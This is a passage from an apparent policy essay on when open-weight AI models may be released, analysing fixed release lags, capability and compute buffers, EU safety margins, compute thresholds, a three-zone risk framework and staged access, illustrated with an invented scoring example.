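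The weights appeared on 25 August, which noze's *GLM-5.3* counts as three days ahead of schedule, so the delay was 11 days. In the invented example, the closed frontier rises by less than a point in that time. Epoch's finding that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capability is therefore very weak evidence about Z.AI's decision to wait. Eleven days can be long enough for the developer's partners to find a fault before release, but most organisations could not improve their defences much in that time.

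### A schedule for American releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust exemption that the leading American developers want from Congress. The developers want the exemption so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model to imitate theirs. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The memo's summary gives no figure for how many months the schedule would allow.

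The schedule is mainly meant to help American models compete. Gupta and his colleagues say the leading labs don't publish even their older models, and that American open releases are one-off events that other companies can't plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. A predictable schedule would give developers a reason to wait for the next American model. Safety would depend on the independent evaluation, which could delay a release past its scheduled date.

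The proposal requires each model to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and give away no valuable intellectual property. Gupta and his colleagues accept that few models may meet all three requirements. In the invented example, a model would have to score above 55 to beat the best downloadable one, and below 60 to need no added safeguards. If the open frontier rose 2 points a month, like the closed one, no model could do both after two and a half months.

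At that point the schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If they kept rejecting models, the companies would have their antitrust exemption and the public would get no weights in return. Congress might reasonably ask whether the companies were trying to make models that would pass. Evaluators would need a threshold fixed in advance and protection from people who wanted the schedule met.

The two halves of the trade could also affect the lag in opposite ways. If cooperation made distillation harder, Chinese open-weight models might fall further behind. But if the American releases were better than the Chinese ones, as the proposal intends, they would bring the best open models closer to the best closed ones.

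### Why a fixed lag sets no limit

Under any fixed lag, the open-release threshold eventually reaches every level that closed models reach. If the lag is *L* months, the threshold in the invented example after *t* months is:

open-release threshold = 70 + 2*t* − 2*L*

It reaches the safeguard threshold of 60 when *t* = *L* − 5, so each extra month of lag delays that by a month.

| Lag | Open-release threshold now | Months until it reaches 60 | Months until it reaches 80 |
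|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 | Already above | 8 |
| 6 months | 58 | 1 | 11 |
| 12 months | 46 | 7 | 17 |
| 24 months | 22 | 19 | 29 |

With a six-month lag, the open-weight threshold passes 60 within about a month. Ten months later it reaches 80, the ceiling for hosted deployment, and the developer could publish the weights of a model as capable as any it is currently willing to host.

Letting the open-weight threshold rise with the frontier would be acceptable if society could cope with more capable unprotected models by the time they were released. Suppose the safe level for an unprotected model is 60 today and better defences raise it by 1 point a month. Under a six-month lag, a threshold that starts at 58 and rises 2 points a month would exceed the safe level after two months. For the lag to remain safe indefinitely, defences would have to improve as fast as the frontier. Without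 checks, relying on a fixed lag means assuming that they will.

A developer could combine the lag with a fixed limit of 60, but then a six-month lag would affect the threshold for only one month, and a twelve-month lag for seven. The lag might still be worth keeping as a waiting period after hosted release, since misuse could reveal that a model that passed the tests was more dangerous than its score suggested.

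Real progress is also uneven. A six-month rule would have allowed open-weight models to have the jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in April 2026 all at once in October, and Moonshot's three-month standard would have allowed them in July. Defenders would have had no more time to prepare than after a minor improvement, although they had much more to prepare for.

If closed developers paused today with the frontier at 70, the threshold under a six-month lag would keep rising for six months, until it also reached 70. The rule would then let others publish equally capable models, even if the closed developers had paused because they thought theirs were too dangerous.

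The lag's starting date can also be ambiguous. A closed developer may first use a model internally, then give it to selected defenders, and only later offer it to the public. If the lag is counted from internal use, much of it could pass before outside defenders see the model. Counting from public release would give them longer, but the lag would never begin if the developer never released its best model. For cyber defence, a sensible starting date would be when the people expected to prepare can first use the model.

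Improvements to published models can also shorten the preparation time. Toner worried that new techniques might suddenly make models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* describes a similar case. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but after further training it scored more than twice as high on exploitation benchmarks, and its cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. Anyone who could afford such training could have improved GLM-5.2 themselves without waiting for Z.AI to release GLM-5.3.

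### How long defenders need

The right lag would depend on how long the slowest defence takes to put in place. Suppose a closed model finds a set of flaws in hospital software within two months, the manufacturer takes another month to fix them, and hospitals need nine months to install the fixes. After a six-month lag, only about a third of the hospitals would have installed them. A twelve-month lag would give them all time to finish, but would be longer than necessary for a browser that updates automatically.

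Even for a browser, delaying open-weight releases can't remove the period when a security fix is public but hasn't reached users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can see a fix once it is published, and a capable open-weight model helps them use it before the update arrives. Sending updates faster would help more here than holding the next model back for longer.

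Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his view with that of Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, who thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. A large software company can use a new model as soon as it has access, while a hospital may have to wait for suppliers, funding and a safe time to turn machines off. Biological defences such as new vaccine capacity would probably take even longer.

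Defenders might also waste the time a delay gives them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expects that lead to continue. He thinks that if companies managed to align their closed models, those models could use the six months to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. He is more pessimistic about how politicians will handle misuse, because he expects them to resist preparing for a disaster and then react strongly to the first one.

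If Alexander is right about politics, the first serious attack matters more than the length of the lag. Hosted safeguards are meant to prevent that attack, and the better they work, the less there will be to alarm politicians before the weights are released. A required lag would then need to come with required preparation, such as making infrastructure operators install fixes within the period. Alexander doesn't call for restrictions. He expects governments to act after a small disaster and before a very large one, and would rather give open-weight models a chance until then. His argument depends on the first AI-assisted attacks being small, which he acknowledges might not be the case with bioterrorism.

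### The case for open models at the frontier

Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, opposes both required lags and the practice of keeping open models behind closed ones. Ben Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and previously led public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models. He objects that OpenAI and Meta were using uncertainty about risk to justify a lasting gap. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, then released the stronger GPT-5 two days later.

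Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He points out that developers aren't the only ones who can prevent harm. Companies that build on a model can filter requests, software makers can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. In August 2025 he judged that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages.

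That judgement has held up poorly for cyber capability, as AISI's results and Epoch's Firefox experiment show. His standard of proof is a stronger point, because a developer could otherwise justify almost any delay by saying that it didn't yet understand its model. But evidence often comes from use, and Brooks accepts that an open model may be impossible to withdraw by then. Hosting a model for a few months is a relatively easy way to gather some of the evidence he asks for while the developer can still withdraw it.

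He also warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone depends on a few companies for capable AI. People who have the weights can inspect a model before trusting it, adapt it to specialised work and keep their data away from its developer. They would keep these benefits under a lag, but always with an older model. A six-month lag amounts to 7 to 7.5 points on Epoch's general index, a little less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A school might not notice that difference, but a company competing with customers of the closed developers would stay behind, because the lag would apply to each new model.

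A narrower rule would answer part of this objection. A lag based on cyber capability could hold back a model that was unusually good at hacking without delaying one that was unusually good at medicine or translation. A lag based on general capability would delay all three, and delaying the last two would be hard to justify.

Microsoft (2026) and the other companies behind this summer's letter on open weights argue that relying only on closed models is itself risky. Outsiders may be unable to detect the models' failures, and if a few providers supply everyone, a breach at one could affect many users. Delaying open releases would leave this problem in place for the most capable models, because those would all be closed.

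The letter's argument that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' is harder to assess. Under a lag, defenders could use closed models that are better than any model attackers can download, which should give defenders an advantage. But they lose that advantage if the closed models refuse to help, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's access programme for defenders could prevent some of these refusals, but a small organisation might not qualify in time to respond to an attack. A government that requires a lag therefore has good reason to require access for defenders too.

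Toner's position is closer to Brooks's than it first appears. Brooks criticises researchers who call for "precautionary friction", which he describes as enforced gaps between closed and open releases. Toner uses the same phrase for the existing practice of releasing open equivalents after closed models, and she rejects indefinite restrictions because she expects them to fail. They differ mainly over whether to welcome a temporary gap before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

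Instead of a gap, Brooks would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document the decision to publish. Such evaluations would test a model's capabilities directly and wouldn't delay a harmless model just because it was new. They would still need a threshold for failure, which Brooks doesn't supply, and they could miss capabilities that people discover only after months of use.

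## Compute and capability buffers

Worst-case fine-tuning covers what an attacker could do on the release date, but not methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer can allow for those, and for test error, with a buffer, a numerical allowance that it subtracts from a threshold:

open-release threshold = safeguard threshold − gain from fine-tuning − test error − expected later improvement

In the invented example, the open-weight threshold is 60 − 8 − 5 − 8 = 39. The new model scores 50 as released, so the developer holds it back. Adding the other two allowances to the fine-tuned score leads to the same decision, because 58 + 5 + 8 = 71, which is above the safeguard threshold of 60. The open-weight threshold is 41 points below the deployment ceiling of 80.

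The last two allowances matter a lot if harm rises steeply with capability. Suppose again that the expected harm from an unprotected model doubles every 5 points. If the test understated a model's capability by 5 points, the model could be twice as harmful as the developer meant to allow, and if later methods then added 8 points, about six times as harmful.

The best downloadable model would also fail the rule, at 55 + 5 + 8 = 68. A developer that followed the rule alone would withhold a model only 3 points better than one attackers already have.

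### Counting an allowance twice

Subtracting all the terms makes sense only if each covers something different. The threshold of 39 is for as-released scores. A fine-tuned score already includes the 8-point gain from fine-tuning, so its limit is 8 points higher, at 60 − 5 − 8 = 47. A model that scored 38 as released and 46 after fine-tuning should pass, but it would fail if the developer compared 46 with 39.

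The safeguard threshold may already include a buffer. Suppose an unprotected model becomes unacceptable at 68, and the developer chose 60 to leave 8 points for later improvement. Subtracting another 8 points would put the as-released threshold at 39 when it should be 47. A developer can avoid this by recording any buffer its safeguard threshold includes.

A forecast of later improvement can also overlap with the fine-tuning gain. Most of gpt-oss's gain on tacit biological knowledge came from training it to use a browser. If a forecaster estimated future gains from how much browsing had helped earlier models, the developer would count that gain twice. The forecast should include only gains beyond those the tester's methods already produced.

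The developer should add the expected gain of 8 points in full, but the allowance for error can be smaller than the sum of the possible errors, because the test and the forecast probably won't both be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. If the test could be off by 5 points and the forecast by 6, and the errors are independent, the combined allowance is about 7.8 points (the square root of 5² + 6²), compared with 11 if they are added directly. With an allowance of 7.8 points, the as-released threshold is about 36.

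### Measuring later improvement in training compute

The 8-point forecast has to come from somewhere. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined fourteen techniques for improving a model after its main training. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

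1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Measure its performance again with the technique.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute needed to reach the improved performance without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In one case, a 200-fold increase in training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. Better feedback for a verifier, a model that checks proposed solutions, raised the score by 8 percentage points. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, that gain is equivalent to using about eight times the training compute (200^(8/20)).

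Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the cost of the original training, although some techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
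| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and search engine | More than 20-fold | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning to browse the web | More than 13-fold | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9-fold | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | More than 26-fold | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | About 10-fold | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

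To apply these figures to a test score, a developer needs to know how many points a given increase in compute adds. Suppose that on the invented test, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. A fivefold gain would then add 7 points and a twentyfold gain 13, which would put the as-released threshold at 40 or 34. The example's 8 points correspond to a compute gain of a little more than sixfold.

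The range is a rough guide at best. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the researchers whose papers they drew on may have chosen tests that favored the techniques. Many gains also apply only to a narrow set of tasks. One combination of techniques in mathematics showed a gain of 1.2 million times, assuming a steady relationship between compute and performance. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these results were implausibly high and took them as a sign that the assumption had failed. A developer using the 10-point conversion would be relying on the same assumption.

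The combined effect of several techniques is also hard to estimate. Multiplying a fivefold gain by a twentyfold gain gives a hundredfold gain, or 20 points on the invented test. That is probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several techniques help with the same task. They had too little data to estimate how much smaller the combined gain would be.

Most of these gains are also relative to a model without the technique. A competent tester will already have used the known techniques, so the buffer needs to cover only later improvements. The verifier result is closer to what a developer needs, because it is a gain over an earlier version of the same method. Davidson and colleagues left the question of how fast the best techniques improve to future research.

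*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) draws on their work to suggest that regulators could add a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so". In the invented example, a tenfold buffer replaces the 8 points with 10 and lowers the as-released threshold to 37. The suggestion applies to compute thresholds in general and doesn't distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones. The argument against a buffer much larger than tenfold is that later techniques are unlikely to make up for several generations of larger training runs.

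That expectation is harder to rely on now that Moonshot has made large gains by training Kimi K3 further. The extra training was a substantial investment, so the result doesn't contradict a claim about cheap techniques. But it means the right buffer depends on how much an attacker can spend.

Davidson and colleagues say a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model. Two equally capable models can therefore need buffers of different sizes, depending on whether their weights are public.

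### The multiples in early safety frameworks

Two early company frameworks defined numerical buffers in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, the same training compute counts as twice the effective compute.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

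The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue during evaluation. If a model fell just short of triggering the alarm in one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for further training during that evaluation. The buffer therefore mainly kept developers from overshooting the threshold during training. Using the same sixfold buffer for an open-weight release would leave little of it to cover improvements made after publication.

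Anthropic also had to turn the sixfold buffer in effective compute into a test score. For tests of autonomous behaviour, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set the warning threshold at half the tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would need to succeed on only about 7% of attempts to reach that threshold. This is clearly cautious, but it doesn't establish that a dangerous model would need six times as much effective compute as one that just reaches the threshold. To check that, Anthropic would have had to know how much effective compute a dangerous model needed.

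Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind wanted tests that a model would pass while still at least one interval short of a critical capability level. It estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

Both companies designed these schedules for models they controlled and could retest. Anthropic planned to stop offering a model to new customers if it later found that its tests had missed a dangerous capability. An open-weight model's buffer has to last as long as people find the published copies useful, rather than just until the next test, as a hosted model's does.

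Suppose new methods add 8 points a year at a steady pace. A developer that hosts its model and tests it every three months needs a 2-point buffer. If it published the weights, it would need 8 points to cover one year and 16 to cover two. The invented example assumes 8 points in total, so the developer has to state what period they cover.

The companies have since moved away from these schedules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it allowed six months of improvement in fine-tuning and other methods before requiring another test. Anthropic measured that improvement in calendar time because it had no better metric. It also left "headroom" of unspecified size in case someone modified a model through the company's fine-tuning products or stole the weights in the months after testing, and it called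 estimating such future effects "very difficult".

An open-weight release is close to theft followed by modification, except that the developer hands over the weights deliberately. If Anthropic found a few months of improvement hard to estimate, a developer should be wary of claiming to estimate several years of it precisely. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a new structure built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

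METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve developers' policies addressed when or how often to test, but a testing schedule doesn't give the size of a buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its treatment of later improvements because the developer mentioned a safety buffer without explaining which improvements it had considered or how it had forecast them.

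*Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, tentatively suggested setting the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, or another company's equivalent, at one-hundredth of the risk at the fourth. If harm doubles every 5 points, a hundredfold difference is about 33 points. A developer could use that as a margin if it hosted models up to the fourth level and published only those below the third. But the proposal compares risk before safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from publishing weights.

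### The EU's safety margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, requires developers that sign the code to include a "safety margin" when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people circumvent or disable.

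These requirements cover much the same ground as the buffer formula, but the chapter requires only an "appropriate" margin, without giving a size. Before putting the model on the market, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report describing the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would stop holding. The AI Office could use these reports to compare developers' margins even though the code doesn't set one.

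The requirement applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but the code calls for safeguards that suit the way a developer releases its model and are robust to attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer publishing weights would therefore find it hard to justify a small margin by citing a filter that users can remove.

If a model's risks become unacceptable, the code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling it, which won't work once the weights are public. So an open-weight model's margin has to account from the start for conditions that would trigger extra safeguards for a hosted model, such as a new fine-tuning method.

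### Compute lines for published weights

Regulators have also set thresholds based on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold affects openness because the Act exempts some open-source models from transparency duties. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the exemption doesn't cover models that regulators classify as posing systemic risk.

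The EU AI Act treats some open-source models more leniently than hosted ones below 10^25 FLOP, but not above it. It doesn't forbid publishing the weights of models above that threshold. The same threshold applies to open-weight and hosted models, so the compute margin between them is zero. The rescinded US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and had no separate capability limit for publishing weights.

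*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that compute thresholds and company frameworks set out what developers should do as capability rises but give little guidance on who may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and tests to assign levels of access. A regulator could do this with compute by requiring safeguards for hosted models above 10^25 FLOP and allowing open-weight release only below 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold margin.

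Raman and colleagues discuss thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP but don't assign them to different kinds of release. In early 2025 they described these as below, at and above the frontier. They considered the lowest threshold the most cautious but warned that it might burden developers unnecessarily. Choosing 10^24 for open weights would still require evidence that models above it were too dangerous to publish.

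Such a line would also have a different purpose from the EU's. It would limit dangerous open-weight models, so it would have to fall over time as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the EU's 10^25 line covered every frontier model at the time. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that it might soon cover hundreds of models, although they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models, which could mean raising the line.

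### How long a tenfold buffer lasts

Suppose that today a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is just capable enough to be unacceptable without safeguards. A regulator allows publication up to 10^24 FLOP, leaving a tenfold buffer. Once training becomes ten times more efficient, a developer can build a model with the dangerous capability without crossing the line. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a buffer of size *B* lasts:

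months = 12 × log(*B*) ÷ log(*g*)

| Buffer | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 33 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The slowest rate is close to the historical pace for language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, estimates that pace as a doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold buffer would last almost 27 months. The faster rates show how quickly the protection could disappear if that estimate is too low or progress has sped up.

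Doubling the buffer from tenfold to twentyfold would make it last less than eight months longer even at the slowest rate in the table, and about three months longer at the fastest. Lowering the threshold regularly would work better. If efficiency tripled every year, the regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Each reduction would bring more small developers under the rule.

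The regulator could instead set the threshold in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. That threshold wouldn't have to fall just because training became more efficient. But working out a model's effective compute requires measuring its performance, so the regulator would lose much of the advantage of knowing before training which models the rule covers.

The calculation applies to new models trained under a fixed compute limit. Better ways to train a model from scratch don't improve copies people have already downloaded. Those copies improve when people find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods, or can afford more training. The 25-month figure therefore doesn't show how long a published model will stay safe.

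### Where compute and danger come apart

Even a compute threshold that regulators update regularly can miss dangerous models, because developers can raise capability in ways that add little to the compute count. As an example of distillation, Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers fine-tuned it on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train, with a range of 4 to 24 times depending on their assumptions.

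Orca's own training used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. That figure excludes the compute used to train its teacher models. A regulator could add some of that compute to the student's total, but would need a rule for dividing it among all the models that learned from the same teachers.

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one, so it can't improve the most capable model. It can usually improve open-weight models, which tend to trail closed models by several months. A hosted model may refuse to answer dangerous questions, but its outputs could still teach an open-weight model general programming or planning skills that help with an attack. The buffer for an open-weight model should therefore allow for distillation from stronger hosted models after its release.

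Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. A regulator that counted only pretraining compute would treat GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 as equal because they share a base model, despite the large gap in their exploitation scores. Counting all later training would help, but the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the tasks and rewards. According to an Epoch AI analysis listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

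People can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when they run it. Davidson and colleagues give an example from AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and selects the most promising. A 300-million-parameter version with a million samples beat a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand. The additional samples improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold would have.

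*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that such gains are easier to scale with reasoning models, which can work on a problem for longer. A host can limit how many requests a customer makes, but someone with a downloaded model is limited only by their hardware and budget. Anthropic planned its early tests of autonomy with roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt. If the cost of running a model fell tenfold, an attacker could make ten such attempts for the same money, so testers need to forecast prices as well as techniques.

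Compute therefore has a narrower use. Raman and colleagues suggest it may work best as an initial measure for finding models that need closer evaluation. Under that approach, a developer could not automatically publish a model that fell below 10^24 FLOP. The developer would still run the capability tests if it had distilled the model from a stronger one or trained it heavily on hacking tasks.

### When test scores run out of room

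Capability tests avoid some of the weaknesses of compute, but a buffer set in test points works only if the test can measure the expected improvement. A model that scores 95% can't gain 13 points, and Astra can't gain any on ExploitBench because it already has a perfect score.

To preserve the buffer after switching to a harder test, a developer would have to find the safeguard threshold on the new scale and estimate again how many points later methods might add. Running both tests on several older models would help. If models near 60 on the old test scored about 30 on the new one, the developer could provisionally place the safeguard threshold at 30, but it couldn't assume that 8 points on the old test equalled 8 on the new one.

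A test can also be too hard. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored zero on gaining full control in ExploitBench, which could mean they were far from succeeding or failed at the last step. This matters particularly for open releases, because a large buffer puts the threshold low on the scale, where a hard test may not distinguish between models.

Small tests create a similar difficulty. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed five tasks as placeholders for its test of autonomy. Each task is worth 20 percentage points, so the developer can't measure an 8-point allowance.

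Scoring partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in the simulated network attack, can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score hides. A developer could measure its buffer in steps if it checked which steps were difficult. If most attacks failed at step 18, a model that reliably reached step 17 might need only one new technique to complete many more attacks.

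## Margins that change with safeguards and defences

With every allowance added, the new model in the invented example scores 71 and fails against a safeguard threshold of 60. It could pass later without any change to the model, if society became harder to harm. Suppose hospitals install security fixes faster and DNA suppliers screen their orders, and the developer raises the safeguard threshold from 60 to 72. The model now passes by a point, and the as-released threshold rises from 39 to 51:

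open-release threshold = 72 − 8 − 5 − 8 = 51

With the deployment ceiling still at 80, the margin falls from 41 points to 29.

The new defences would have to be very effective to justify a 12-point change. If the expected harm from an unprotected model doubles every 5 points, a model at 72 would do about 5.3 times as much harm as one at 60, so the defences would have to prevent about 81% of the harm from the model at 72 to bring it down to the same level.

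The margin also shrinks only because the ceiling stays the same. Defences that stop someone with a downloaded model should also stop someone who has jailbroken a hosted one, so the developer could argue for raising its ceiling to 92. The margin would then return to 41 points, even though the developer could still publish the model. When defences change, the open-release threshold is therefore a better guide than the margin to whether the model can be published.

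### Four dimensions of a threshold

Tse and colleagues build their framework for open-weight models around this kind of adjustment. They start with the "red lines" and "yellow lines" in a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line is an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biological threats or cyber offence. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. To adapt these lines to open weights, the developer considers four dimensions:

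- The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the rules and oversight that apply there. A host can impose the same conditions on every customer, but a downloaded copy might run in a hospital or on a home computer that nobody monitors.
- The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, such as an attacker, a careless operator or a flaw in the model. Publishing the weights exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once.
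- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Tse and colleagues pay most attention to bottlenecks, the abilities that decide whether an attack can succeed at all.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Their examples include checks on DNA orders, stronger network security and teaching people to recognise manipulation.

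The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb.

An open-weight model can cross the same threshold with a lower score at release because attackers can fine-tune it. If the threshold is 60, a model that scores 55 stays below it when hosted, but an attacker who downloads the weights might fine-tune the model to 63.

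The dimensions overlap, so a developer can easily count the same factor twice. For example, fine-tuning increases the threat source because more people can modify the model, and it increases the enabling capability because they can make the model more dangerous.

Resilience is harder to determine. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but people can download published weights almost anywhere. A developer in a country with well-defended hospitals would therefore have to consider hospitals elsewhere, and a pandemic could cross borders. The relevant level of resilience is probably closer to that of the weakest likely target than to the average.

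Tse and colleagues also expect open releases to strengthen resilience by giving defenders models they can adapt. That could make the case for a release circular, because a developer might count defences that people will build only after the release. A cautious developer would count only defences already in place.

### What the three zones permit

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

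| Zone | Risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after people modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users or particular purposes, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
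| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

If the boundaries in the invented example were 60 and 80, the new model's adjusted score of 71 would put it in the yellow zone. The developer could host it or share it with vetted researchers. Once better defences had raised the lower boundary to 72, the model would move into the green zone.

The yellow zone changes most for open weights, because the usual precautions (identity checks, filters and oversight of use) require the developer to host the model. A model in the yellow zone should therefore presumably stay behind restricted access until new evidence moves it to the green zone. Tse and colleagues list staged release as an option, but they don't say which zone the model must be in at the last stage.

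Tse and colleagues say that if a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the response must come from the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that distribute models and the companies that run them.

The framework gives a direction but no number for the size of the margin or for how much extra resilience would offset a given increase in capability. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions together. Two developers could apply that advice in good faith to the same model and end up 20 points apart. The lack of a number is defensible, because nobody has the data to derive one and an invented figure would look more precise than it was. Judgment can also account for factors a test score doesn't measure, such as the cost of running the model.

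### Whether the rule can bind a company that helped write it

Z.AI co-wrote the framework, publishes weights as part of its business, and would make the judgment about its own models. With a numerical threshold, outsiders could catch the company publishing a model that scored too high. If the rule relied on holistic judgment instead, Z.AI could justify the release by saying that defences had improved, and it would clearly break the rule only by publishing a model it had itself judged too dangerous.

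Z.AI has the same freedom over how thoroughly it tests GLM-5.3, because it could justify either of two levels of evaluation by choosing which benchmark to use. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and standardised evaluation for those that match them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in Z.AI's own results, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find software flaws. It trailed by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit them.

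The framework's procedural requirements would be easier to enforce. Tse and colleagues want developers to do worst-case fine-tuning, give auditors full access, and retest whenever they materially change a model's training, tools or form of release. An outsider could check whether Z.AI had done these things if it published enough detail, but the framework is voluntary, so nobody can compel it to do so.

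Z.AI could bind itself more tightly by writing down, before it tests a model, which defences it is relying on, what score would stop the release and who could overrule the decision. OpenAI said it had set thresholds of this kind before testing gpt-oss, but it kept them private, so METR could not check them. Giving a copy to an outside organisation would solve that problem, even if the public never saw it. Concordia AI would be an awkward choice because it wrote the framework with Z.AI.

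### Staged access

A developer can also justify a smaller margin by widening access gradually and learning from each step. Thinking Machines describes a path with several stages: a hosted service for a limited group, a monitored public service, hosted fine-tuning, and possibly publication of the weights. In hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain the model with their own data while the company keeps the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour that stage.

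The early-access stage lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing for this purpose. Vetted defenders who can fine-tune the model can build protective tools. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings. Earlier research of this kind showed how easily refusals can be removed. The developer can then monitor public use to see how people try to misuse the model, while it can still intervene.

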